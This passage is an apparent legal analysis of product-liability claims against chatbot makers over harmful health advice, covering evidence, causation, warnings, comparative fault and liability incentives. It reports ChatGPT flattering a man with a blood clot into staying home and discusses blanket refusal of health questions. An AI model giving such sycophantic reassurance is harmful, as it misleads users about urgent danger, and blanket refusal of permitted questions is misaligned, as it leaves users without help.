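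In Winters's case, jurors could therefore consider the safety notes and GPT-5's lower rate of flattery on the strict liability claim, while the judge could tell them to disregard that evidence on negligence. If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claim fails and the evidence can't be used this way. In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence excludes later measures as proof of a defect as well as of negligence, though a plaintiff can use them to show feasibility if the company disputes it. The same improvement could reach the jury in San Francisco Superior Court but be excluded from a federal trial such as *Lyons*.

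Neither rule covers what OpenAI did before the injury, such as withdrawing the flattering update in April 2025. Winters can also argue that the admission about long conversations describes how ChatGPT worked and is not itself a repair.

*Barker* lets California jurors use hindsight to judge whether a design carried "excessive preventable danger", so OpenAI cannot defeat a strict liability claim just by saying that nobody had foreseen this kind of injury. But under the jury instructions, jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture. For a truck, that is the day it left the factory, but GPT-4o never left OpenAI's computers, and the company kept revising it for as long as Winters used it. The sensible date is that of the version that gave the harmful answer, in June or July 2025. Winters's lawyers have made that date harder to argue for by pleading, in the standard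 words, that the model was defective "when it left Defendants' exclusive control". OpenAI could use that phrase to argue for the launch date in May 2024, when fewer safeguards were available.

### Proof when answers vary

Unlike a tyre with a weak bead, which has the defect every day, a chatbot may answer the same question well one day and badly another. Grok 4.1 did this on about 15% of the questions that Xiao and colleagues repeated, and they could not tell whether chance or an unannounced update was responsible. This variation complicates the claim that a different design would have given Winters better advice, though he can still prove what ChatGPT told him because he has the messages.

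Experts can deal with this by repeating the test. An older study, *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, combined 9 prompts with 391 simulated patients and ran each combination 10 times, for 35,190 answers. The repeated runs made it possible to separate the variation among answers to identical questions from the variation caused by different wording. In a lawsuit, an expert could replay Winters's conversation up to the question about his groin a thousand times each with the original design and with the proposed safeguard.

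Failure rates can then support an inference about the particular answer that caused the harm. Suppose the original design misses 22% of emergencies and the safer one misses 8%, as Grok 4.1 and ChatGPT-5.5 did in Xiao's test. The safer design would catch at least 14 of every 22 emergencies that the original misses, or 64%, even if the original also misses every emergency that the safer one does. It would therefore more likely than not have caught a typical miss. A safeguard meets this standard whenever it cuts the miss rate by more than half. If it cut the rate only from 22% to 12%, it might catch only 10 of every 22 misses, or 45%, and the plaintiff would need further evidence.

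OpenAI's claim of a 50% improvement in long conversations is hard to interpret without the starting rate. It could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, which would cut unsafe responses by three quarters, or from 40% to 60%, which would cut them by only a third.

An average may also mislead. OpenAI can argue that Winters's clot was harder to spot than a typical emergency, and it can cite the retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues to challenge any experiment that changes the format of the questions. Replaying the actual conversation avoids both objections, but it requires the version of GPT-4o that Winters used, with its instructions and his stored memories. His lawyers should make sure that OpenAI preserves all of this. In their complaint, they currently ask the court to order the permanent destruction of GPT-4o, even though it is the best evidence that they and many other plaintiffs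 have.

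## Would a better warning have changed the outcome, and is the user partly at fault?

A failure-to-warn claim raises a similar problem of proof. Even if the label on Winters's screen was inadequate, he has to show that he would have noticed an adequate warning and acted on it, and that doing so would have prevented his embolism. A warning that appeared only hours before the emergency might have come too late for doctors to keep the clots out of his lungs.

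Doctors can testify about the medical part. The rest is harder, because jurors have to decide what someone would have done if the warning had been better. After an injury, almost anyone will testify that they would have obeyed a warning, and the company will usually reply that the injured person would have ignored it.

### The heeding presumption

Some courts help the injured person by presuming that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning, unless the maker produces evidence to the contrary. This heeding presumption comes from comment j's assumption that people heed warnings. The Texas Supreme Court reasoned in *Technical Chemical Co. v. Jacobs* (1972) that an injured user should have the benefit of the same assumption when the seller gave no adequate warning.

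New Jersey's highest court adopted the presumption in an asbestos case, *Coffman v. Keene Corp.* (1993), but admitted that it rested more on policy than on proof that people obey warnings. The court wanted to encourage manufacturers to provide warnings and to spare juries speculative testimony. California courts have generally not adopted the presumption, and a federal judge applying California law declined to use it in *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001). Winters should therefore expect to have to prove that he would have heeded a warning.

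Where the presumption applies, a maker can rebut it with evidence that the user already knew of the danger or habitually ignored similar warnings. In *Sharpe v. Bestop* (1998), a New Jersey court let the maker of a jeep's soft top rely on the fact that the driver had ignored warnings to wear a seat belt. The Texas Supreme Court went further in *General Motors v. Saenz* (1993), where a truck overloaded with a water tank had crashed. A plate on the door gave the truck's weight limit, and the manual warned against exceeding it. The court refused to presume that the owner would have followed a clearer warning, because following the existing one would have prevented the accident.

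OpenAI could try the same argument with "Check important info", because a user who had checked with a doctor might have avoided harm. But ChatGPT's label doesn't give users an exact instruction, as the weight limit did for the truck's owner. A user who never read the label can also argue that it was defective because it was too small, in which case the failure to read it supports the claim.

### *Himes v. Somatics*

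Michelle Himes had tried at least nine drugs for severe depression before one of her doctors treated her with electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the head to induce a seizure. She alleged that her 26 sessions caused brain damage and permanent memory loss, and that Somatics, which made the device, had not warned her doctor of those risks. The doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even if he had been warned, and Somatics argued that this defeated her claim.

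The California Supreme Court disagreed in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (Groban, 2024). A patient can prove causation by showing that her doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that an "objectively prudent person" in her position would then have refused the treatment, even against the doctor's advice. Jurors can consider how ill the patient was, which alternatives she had tried and how much the treatment was likely to help. Her own testimony is relevant but does not settle the question, because she gives it knowing how the treatment turned out.

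The court limited this objective test to prescription drugs and medical devices and expressed no view on other products. It also did not decide what happens if the doctor would never have read the warning. Boranian, writing on a blog for defence lawyers, reports that plaintiffs are already trying to stretch the ruling.

An objective test would suit some chatbot cases. Sam Nelson, for example, cannot testify about what he would have done, and Groban noted that the test is particularly useful when the patient has died. A jury could easily find that a prudent 19-year-old would not have taken Xanax after reading that the mixture could stop his breathing. OpenAI could argue that Nelson's earlier drug use was part of his circumstances. His parents could answer that he asked about the combination, which suggests he cared about the reply.

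*Himes* also requires jurors to consider the warning together with the advice that would have accompanied it. A chatbot, like a doctor, can calm a person's fears about a risk. If ChatGPT had mentioned blood clots to Winters and then praised him for staying at home, a jury might doubt that he would have gone to hospital. His lawyers therefore need to propose a warning that replaces the reassurance instead of preceding it.

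### The same evidence cuts both ways

OpenAI can defend against the warning claim by arguing that users ignore warnings. But if that is true, its disclaimers protect few people, and the case for a safer design under comment l becomes stronger. If users do heed warnings, the disclaimers are more useful, but leaving out a specific warning probably caused some injuries.

Plaintiffs have the opposite difficulty, because an expert who testifies that nobody reads the label helps their design claim but damages their warning claim. They may plead both claims in the alternative, and the two are consistent if the expert distinguishes between types of warning. People may ignore a permanent line of small print but still react to a message that their symptoms could mean a clot.

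The usual standard of proof makes the problem worse. Suppose that 100 users a year come to serious harm, and that a one-sentence warning would have saved 30 of them. The chance that it would have saved a typical user among the 100 is 30%, which falls short of the required "more likely than not". Without better evidence about individual users, all 100 would lose their warning claims, and the company would pay nothing, even to the 30 the warning would have saved. With a heeding presumption, it might have to pay all 100. Evidence about how each user behaved is the best way to avoid both results. The 70 whom the warning could not have saved would need a design claim to recover compensation.

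### Do product warnings change behaviour?

*Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox et al., 1997) pooled earlier experiments and found that, on average, people behaved more safely when a product carried a warning. But compliance depends a great deal on how hard it is to comply. In experiments by Wogalter, Allison and McKenna (1989), people mixing chemicals were far more likely to put on the recommended protective equipment when it was close at hand than when they had to fetch it. Following a warning to put down a phone and go to an emergency department is much harder than that, especially for someone without insurance.

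It also helps if a warning tells people what to do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu et al., 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 127 papers on messages that appeal to fear. These messages generally worked, but they were more effective when they also explained how to respond to the danger.

### Experiments with chatbot disclaimers

Zhou and colleagues tested whether fuller warnings work better than the usual line, "AI can make mistakes." They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups, which all read the same five health conversations with a simulated chatbot. One group saw only the usual line at the bottom of the screen. The other four first read a series of cards about the risks of chatbots, each with an example of a bad answer.

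On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.13 in the group that saw only the usual line and 2.73 in the groups that read the cards. The standardised difference was 0.45, a small to medium effect. A randomly chosen person who had read the cards would report less trust than a randomly chosen person who had not roughly 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Cards about health risks reduced trust more than general cards, by a further 0.26. Explaining how the technology produces errors made no significant difference.

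But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. The confidence score was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who knew more about AI, those who read the cards did report more confidence than those who saw only the usual line. The cards therefore made people warier but did not necessarily help them tell a safe question from a dangerous one.

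The experiment partly supports Winters's argument that OpenAI could have written a more effective warning. It measured what people reported, not whether they went to a doctor. The website also made participants wait five seconds on each card and rate its importance, so they paid more attention than most users would. Because every group saw at least a warning, the results cannot show whether the standard line has any effect of its own.

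An earlier experiment, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), compared a standing disclaimer with no disclaimer. It asked 400 people to answer difficult logic questions and count the contents of jars in photographs. Participants answered alone, read advice from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong, and answered again, with a bonus for correct answers. A disclaimer urging them to verify the advice helped them follow good advice and reject bad advice on the logic questions, but not on the counting task. The other two methods tested did not achieve even that. In general, the methods made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but also less likely to follow correct advice.

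This is some evidence that a plain disclaimer can work, which helps OpenAI. But the logic questions contained everything participants needed to check the advice. Winters could not check for a clot by reading ChatGPT's answer more carefully, so he was more like someone guessing at a jar.

The evidence on medical advice is less encouraging for companies. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people respond to a chatbot's advice about symptoms, the effect of disclaimers on willingness to seek a second opinion varied by scenario. The researchers concluded that disclaimers are "not reliable safeguards against over-reliance". Participants also tended to think the chatbot sounded confident even when the researchers had worded its answer tentatively.

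### Showing how uncertain an answer is

A company could instead have the chatbot show how uncertain each answer is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of doing this on 192 people, who each answered eight hard medical questions with a chatbot's help. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

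| What the participant saw | Agreed with the chatbot | Clicked a link | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about uncertainty | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | no significant change | 61.7% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Doubtful words highlighted in red | 73.0% | no significant change | 64.8% |

Highlighting doubtful words made people agree with the chatbot more often, and scoring each step of its reasoning made them check less. One possible explanation is that people assume a chatbot has already checked its answer if it marks the weak points. No display made a significant difference to accuracy.

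These participants all had degrees and experience with chatbots, and they were answering factual questions about other people's illnesses. Even so, a plaintiff who argues that ChatGPT should have displayed its uncertainty needs a test of that particular display, since some displays could increase reliance. A company that adds such a display without testing it may make its product less safe while appearing more candid.

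OpenAI might also argue that regular users learn from experience how far to trust a chatbot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people learn this only if someone tells them when the chatbot is wrong. Across four experiments, participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong was no less persuasive (48%, compared with 38%). These experiments did not test disclaimers, but they weaken the argument that Winters should have noticed ChatGPT's mistakes himself, because he seldom learned whether its medical answers were correct until he reached the hospital.

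### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some warnings may do harm. California and New York require certain chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a person. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders may not protect people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for company. Repeatedly telling a lonely person that their companion is not real could deepen their distress.

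The two researchers did not run an experiment, and they call for research on how and when to give such reminders. They also expect less harm in less emotionally intense conversations, so their argument does not count against telling someone with a sore leg about blood clots. It matters more in suits over emotional dependence, where a company could answer a demand for constant reminders by pointing out that nobody has shown them to be safe.

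### Misuse, assumption of risk and comparative fault

Even if a better warning would have prevented the injury, a company can argue that the user was to blame. Three defences cover different kinds of conduct and affect damages differently.

Misuse means using a product in a way that its maker could not reasonably have foreseen. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was too extraordinary to foresee. Asking ChatGPT about a symptom cannot meet that test, because OpenAI reports that hundreds of millions of people ask the chatbot about health. A ban in the terms of use does not help the company either, because a company that forbids a use has evidently foreseen it.

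Assumption of risk means knowingly and voluntarily accepting a danger. One form is a signed waiver, and another covers activities such as contact sports, where the risk is inherent and the other players have no duty to remove it. In most other situations, California courts since *Knight v. Jewett* (1992) have treated the user's choice to face a known danger as part of comparative fault. The user must have understood the particular danger, so someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes has not accepted the risk of an undiagnosed embolism just by knowing that.

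Comparative fault reduces damages by the user's share of the blame. California applies it to strict liability as well as negligence, following *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). A user there who suffers $2 million of harm and bears 60% of the fault still receives $800,000. Florida, where Winters lives, changed its law in 2023 so that a person who is more than 50% at fault generally recovers nothing. OpenAI's terms choose California law, which may leave the company worse off on this point than Florida law would.

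Under section 402A, a seller had no defence if the user had merely failed to discover a defect, but did have one if the user knew of the defect and unreasonably used the product anyway. Courts that now use comparative fault do not always keep that distinction, but it makes sense for chatbots. A user who knew that an answer was probably wrong and followed it anyway is much more clearly to blame than one who did not check it for errors because it seemed right.

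### OpenAI's defence in *Raine*

OpenAI has already used several of these arguments against the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. They sued the company that August, calling his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide and that ChatGPT had brought the subject up 1,275 times.

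OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told the chatbot about having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to the filing, he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

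OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing. He accused the company of blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act, and of having no explanation for the chatbot's answers in the last hours of Adam's life.

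Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not settle causation. Under California law, as Groban restated it, a defendant's conduct can be a substantial factor if its contribution was "more than negligible or theoretical", even if there were other causes. OpenAI can still argue that ChatGPT's contribution did not meet that standard, and the jury would need the whole chat history to decide.

The 100 referrals are OpenAI's best evidence that it did not fail to warn. A plaintiff who asks for one more referral will struggle to explain why it would have worked when the others had not. But so many referrals also support the design claim. If the monitoring system worked as the family alleges, OpenAI had information that Adam was in danger and that the referrals were not keeping him safe. At some point a careful company would try something else, such as contacting a parent or having a person review the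 conversation. What ChatGPT wrote between the referrals could also have undermined them.

The argument that Adam breached the terms is weaker. OpenAI would have to connect the breach to his death, and the lack of a parent's permission does not explain what ChatGPT wrote. If Adam got around a safeguard, jurors could ask how difficult that was and whether OpenAI knew that teenagers did it. In December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still fighting the company in court over similar deaths.

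### A user who ignored a specific warning

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her calf is swollen after a long flight. The chatbot replies that this could be a blood clot, that a clot can kill if it reaches the lungs, and that she should go to an emergency department now. She stays home because she has a meeting, and suffers an embolism.

Her warning claim should fail, because the warning was adequate and she did not follow it. Misuse is not a defence, since she used the chatbot as its maker expected. But she understood the particular danger and chose to face it, so a jury could assign her most or all of the fault. For a design claim, she would need to identify a feasible change that would have altered her decision, and it is hard to think of one.

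The result could be different if she had replied that she could not afford the hospital and the chatbot had then helped her plan a week of rest at home. That later answer would have undermined a good warning. She would still bear some of the fault, but she could argue that a safer chatbot would have repeated the warning and told her about cheaper urgent care.

### A user whom the chatbot talked out of seeking care

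Winters's messages help him prove that he would have heeded a warning. He took ChatGPT's advice on supplements and rest, and asked it how to get back to his chair when he was on the floor. OpenAI cannot easily argue both that he trusted ChatGPT far too much and that he would have ignored it if it had told him to call 911. OpenAI can point to the occasions when ChatGPT mentioned a doctor and he did not see one, but ChatGPT accompanied those mentions with reasons to think he was managing well without one.

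An objective test would help him prove causation but weaken his position on fault. A prudent person who was too dizzy to walk would surely have gone to hospital after a clear warning. But OpenAI will argue that a prudent person would have gone even without a warning, particularly when people at church were urging it. A jury could accept both points and award damages, but reduce them for his share of the fault.

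Winters's best answer is that ChatGPT helped cause the carelessness OpenAI blames him for. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing* (1972), a young worker crushed his hand in a punch press that had no guard. New Jersey's highest court refused to let the maker blame him for putting his hand there, because a guard would have prevented it. Winters can argue that a chatbot's maker has a similar duty not to persuade sick people to stay at home. He is less likely to escape comparative fault entirely under California's broader rule in *Daly*, but a jury may still assign him only a small share if it believes he stayed because ChatGPT told him he was brave to do so.

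### A minor

Suppose a 14-year-old asks a chatbot about a severe headache and a stiff neck, which can be signs of meningitis. The chatbot suggests painkillers and sleep, and the child tells nobody until the next day.

California law judges a child's conduct against that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience. A disclaimer that might make an adult's reliance look careless is therefore weaker evidence that a child was careless. Few 14-year-olds know which symptoms are urgent. A company that accepts users from the age of 13 also could not call a 14-year-old's use unforeseeable. A child can usually cancel the contract, which weakens any defence based on its terms.

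The company has a stronger argument that the parents were partly at fault. If the child died and the parents sued for their own loss, a California jury could reduce a parent's damages for that parent's carelessness, such as ignoring obvious signs of illness. It would be harder to blame parents who did not know about the conversation, and they would have had a chance to act if the chatbot had told the child to wake an adult at once.

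## What each liability rule rewards in safety engineering

Courts assign the cost of an injury after it happens, but companies choose their safeguards beforehand, and the choice depends partly on what they expect courts to do. A court or legislature could adopt any of five rules for chatbots:

1. The disclaimer rule: a company owes nothing if it told users not to rely on the chatbot's answers.
2. The warning rule: it owes nothing if it gave users an adequate warning of the danger.
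3. The intermediary rule: it owes nothing if it adequately warned a doctor, hospital or business that stands between it and the user.
4. The design rule: it owes damages if it left out a safeguard that was worth the cost.
5. Full liability: it pays for all the harm its chatbot causes, however safe the design.

These rules are simplified. California law combines the warning and design rules, and full liability goes further than strict liability, which still requires an injured person to prove a defect.

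### The Hand formula

The design rule needs a test of when a safeguard is worth its cost. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit about a sunken barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted the lines that held the *Anna C* and five other barges to a Manhattan pier. The barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

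Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Hand held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. The formula can therefore also help decide comparative fault. The burden can include non-monetary losses, and Hand considered the attendant's freedom, writing that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". For a chatbot, the burden includes the useful answers users would no longer get.

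Ausness's *Danger Is My Business* describes how courts and scholars brought similar reasoning into product law in the 1980s. On this view, a manufacturer should keep spending on safety until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. The official commentary to the Third Restatement likewise states that society "does not benefit from products that are excessively safe". The law therefore does not require every feasible safeguard.

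### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot answers health questions from the public. Without precautions, its mistakes cause 20 serious injuries a year, each costing $2 million. All figures in this example are invented. The company has three options.

- It can show a banner that tells users to check health answers with a professional. The banner costs $0.1 million a year and prevents 10% of the injuries.
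- It can add escalation, so that the chatbot urges users to get emergency help when they describe danger signs. Escalation costs $8 million and prevents 60% of the injuries that remain after the banner. It also sends some healthy people to hospital, which costs those users $5 million.
- It can refuse all health questions. This prevents every injury, but the company loses $15 million in revenue and users lose $60 million in benefits.

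The banner passes Hand's test because it costs $0.1 million and prevents two injuries, which would cost $4 million. Escalation also passes, because its burden is $13 million, including the needless visits, and it prevents an average of 10.8 of the other 18 injuries, which would cost $21.6 million. Replacing both with refusal fails, because it would save $27.5 million ($14.4 million in remaining injuries and $13.1 million in safeguard costs) but cost users $60 million.

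Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, recommends this step-by-step version, called the marginal Hand formula, for chatbot cases. Looking at each step separately can change the result. If refusing health questions cost users only $35 million, it would look worthwhile next to doing nothing, which costs $40 million, but it would still be worse than the banner and escalation together. A plaintiff's expert who compared refusal only with doing nothing could therefore mislead a jury.

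The table shows what each choice costs society and what it costs the company, in millions of dollars. Society's cost under refusal excludes the company's lost revenue, because some of that money would go to competitors.

| Choice | Injuries a year | Cost to society | Cost to company: disclaimer rule | Cost to company: design rule | Cost to company: full liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
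| Banner | 18 | 36.1 | 0.1 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| Banner and escalation | 7.2 | 27.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 22.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | at least 60 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Under the disclaimer rule, the company adds only the banner, because escalation would cost another $8 million and save it nothing. Under the design rule, it builds both safeguards for $8.1 million. Without escalation, it could have to pay for all 18 injuries a year that still occur with the banner. Escalation would have prevented 60% of them, so each injured user could argue that it would more likely than not have prevented theirs. With both safeguards in place, the 7.2 people a year who still get hurt receive nothing.

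Full liability makes the company pay those people $14.4 million, which raises its total cost with both safeguards to $22.5 million. Refusing to answer costs it only $15 million, so it refuses, although that is the worst outcome for society. The company has little reason to count the $60 million, because people rarely sue over an answer they didn't get.

Under full liability, the company would build both safeguards instead of refusing if refusal would cost it more than $22.5 million in revenue. Full liability therefore works best when a company earns a lot from health answers. A general-purpose chatbot company may earn so little from them that it can stop giving them with little loss of revenue. If it would lose less than $8.1 million, it would refuse even under the design rule.

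The example assumes that refusal prevents every injury, which makes refusal look better than it is. Some users would turn to a search engine or a less careful chatbot and be injured as a result. Those injuries would make refusal even worse for society without costing the company any more.

### What a developer would do under each rule

| Rule | Build | Measure | Log | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
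| Disclaimer | A broad notice that users can't miss | Whether users saw the notice | Each display of the notice | Advertising that invites reliance |
| Warning | Specific warnings for known dangers | Which dangers exist and whether users notice the warnings | The wording and timing of each warning | Answers and promotion that contradict the warnings |
| Intermediary | Guidance for clinicians and business customers | Whether they received and understood it | Delivery and acknowledgement | Health features that reach the public directly |
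| Design | Safeguards worth their cost | Missed emergencies, false alarms and the effects of alternatives | Test results and reasons for rejecting a safeguard | Versions that do worse than a feasible alternative |
| Full liability | Whatever costs the company less than the injuries it prevents | Actual injuries, including those after a conversation ends | What users did next, if they agree to share it | Any use that costs more in damages than it earns |

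Under the disclaimer rule, a company has no legal reason to find out how often its chatbot misses an emergency. It would do better to spend its money on proof that users saw the notice. It would also prefer a broad notice to a specific one, because a broad notice covers more claims, even if users learn less from it. To protect their reputations, some companies would still build systems for escalating emergencies.

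The warning rule gives the company a reason to look for dangers, since it has to describe them. But it can also reward the company for adding warnings that make no one safer. Another banner that costs $100,000 saves the company money on average if it has more than a 1-in-20 chance of defeating a single $2 million claim. Extra banners also clutter the product for users. Courts can discourage clutter by treating a buried warning as inadequate, but the company still has little reason to prevent injuries that happen despite a good warning.

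The intermediary rule would encourage the company to sell to clinicians and tell them in detail where its model fails. That could make patients safer if the clinicians have time to check the answers. If sending the information is enough to avoid liability, though, the company gains nothing by finding out whether they have time. It could also license its model to start-ups, send each a list of known faults and leave them to deal with the public. *Webb* makes this harder by requiring that a supplier reasonably rely on its customer to pass on warnings, so the company needs evidence that its customers do so.

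The design rule rewards the broadest testing, because the company may have to explain years later why it left something out. Its main weakness is that jurors see the injured user but not the healthy people who went to hospital unnecessarily. Suppose a more sensitive detector would prevent one more injury, saving $2 million, but cause $3 million in additional needless hospital visits. A company that expected jurors to overlook those visits might install the detector, even though society would be $1 million worse off.

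The rule also depends on courts knowing which safeguards work. If jurors wrongly believed that escalation was infeasible, the company could rely on the banner alone. It might also offer escalation as a setting that users can switch on, because the law often lets manufacturers sell safety equipment as an optional extra, as Ausness notes. This setting would not help users who don't know they are in danger.

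Full liability doesn't require a court to judge the design. The company has the data and pays for the injuries, so it has reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent them, including methods that no plaintiff's expert has thought of. Hylton (2013) explains in *The Law and Economics of Products Liability* that negligence and strict liability give companies roughly the same incentive to take care. In the example, too, the company would build both safeguards under either the design rule or full liability if refusal were impossible.

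According to Hylton, the difference is that strict liability also adds the cost of the remaining injuries to the product's price, which steers buyers towards safer products. This works poorly for a free chatbot, which has no price to raise. The company could charge for health answers, but then some of the people who most need free advice would lose it.

### Does liability make products safer?

The example assumes that companies respond to liability as the arithmetic predicts. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that the response is strong enough to justify the expense. Companies already lose customers when their products hurt people, and many must meet safety regulations. Liability improves safety only by adding to those pressures, and it may add little for widely sold products.

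Polinsky and Shavell's evidence includes studies of small aircraft. Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than it had before. A study by John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on deaths in motor vehicles between 1950 and 1988. For each dollar that victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. In a later reply to critics, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell compare this to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn.

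With legal costs on that scale, if the company faced full liability, built both safeguards and paid every injured user, the $14.4 million in damages would bring at least another $14.4 million in legal costs. The total cost to society would rise to $41.9 million, more than the $40 million cost of having no safeguards and no lawsuits. If the company paid half the legal costs, its total cost with both safeguards would be $29.7 million, so a company with $30 million of health revenue would only just prefer building them to refusal.

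Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, object that aircraft are not typical, because the technology that makes a plane fly also prevents its most serious accidents. They point out that Graham's own case studies mostly found that liability had contributed to safer cars, sometimes by speeding up improvements. They also cite 1983 interviews in which executives of large firms ranked liability above regulation and reputation as an influence on design. The same interviews suggested that liability often gave manufacturers no clear direction. Lawsuits can also uncover dangers that reporters and regulators then pursue, so the effects of liability, press coverage and regulation are hard to separate.

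Polinsky and Shavell answered that their critics had cited no study showing that liability reduced accidents. The dispute is partly about who should bear the burden of proof. Goldberg and Zipursky think it unreasonable to reject a whole body of law because the data are poor. Polinsky and Shavell reply that courts and scholars never properly justified that law.

The sceptics' argument is weaker for chatbots than for planes. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability is more useful where market forces and regulation are weak. Someone who buys a plane has good reason to study its safety record, but a ChatGPT user has no comparable record of missed blood clots, and no American regulator approves the answers. The technology that makes a chatbot pleasant to talk to can also make it less safe, unlike the technology that keeps a plane in the air. Hylton argues that markets do badly with products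 whose usefulness is obvious and whose risks are hidden, which fairly describes a chatbot that gives medical advice.

Zhang argues that competition among chatbots and other sources can correct much misinformation. That may be true of a false claim about history, which a reader can correct a week later, but a person with a blood clot may not have time to compare sources.

### Does liability discourage new products?

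Some liability seems to encourage innovation. In a study of large American firms in the 1980s, Viscusi and Moore found that those with higher liability insurance costs generally spent more on research and development. Average liability costs raised research intensity by 15%, but very high costs reduced it. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) cite their earlier finding that companies patented fewer medical devices in states that had reduced doctors' malpractice liability. A likely explanation is that doctors who could be sued had been more willing to buy safer devices.

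Actual lawsuits had a more mixed effect. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. When a company faced mass litigation over one type of device, it became about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to introduce another device of that type. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered soon after it ended. Competitors that sold the same type of device cut back about half as much. The researchers found no decline in other types of device or in patenting.

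The newer devices also appeared safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the reported problems with devices introduced during and after the litigation. Galasso and Luo didn't know how often doctors used each device, so they couldn't calculate the risk per patient, but the companies' patents also suggested that the newer devices were safer.

Companies may pause partly because they fear a redesign will help prove that the old product was defective. California's decision in *Ault*, which lets jurors hear about later repairs in strict liability cases, could create the same fear in chatbot companies. A seven-year delay would be much more damaging in a field where companies release new models every few months. So far OpenAI has not behaved this way. It kept announcing new safeguards in 2026 while facing a dozen coordinated suits.

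Jurors may also judge new risks more harshly than familiar ones. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* warns that this bias could discourage new products that are safer overall. Galasso and Luo cite an experiment in which judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to newer ones with uncertain risks, even when the newer ones were safer on average. This bias could affect escalation. Someone who crashes while rushing to hospital after a false alarm knows whom to sue, but people may never learn that escalation saved them.

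### When a supplier leaves the market

Medical implants provide the clearest evidence that companies will abandon a risky use. Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after problems with its product, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Large suppliers then began withdrawing from the implant market, refusing to supply even manufacturers that had nothing to do with either product.

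*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patenting of other implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. It estimated the cost of the lost devices at at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer injuries. Polymer patenting did not fall significantly, even at DuPont, because implants were a small part of the suppliers' business. The suppliers made the same choice as the company in the example that refuses health questions to avoid paying more in damages than it earns from answering them.

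Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen again, because the harms are hard to predict and many innovators are small enough to go bankrupt. If a start-up's symptom checker injured people and the start-up could not pay, the injured people would sue the developer of the model. The developer might then stop supplying health businesses altogether, including the careful ones. Since it could still sell the model to banks and law firms, it would lose much less than the patients who depended on the health businesses.

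### Tests that could become evidence

A company that tests whether its chatbot misses emergencies creates documents that a plaintiff can use. Under the warning rule, a test that finds a danger proves that the company knew about it. Under the design rule, the test could be the company's best defence or the strongest evidence against it, depending on how the company responded. Full liability gives the company the least reason to avoid testing, because it has to pay whether or not it knew. Even then, evidence that it ignored a known danger could lead to punitive damages.

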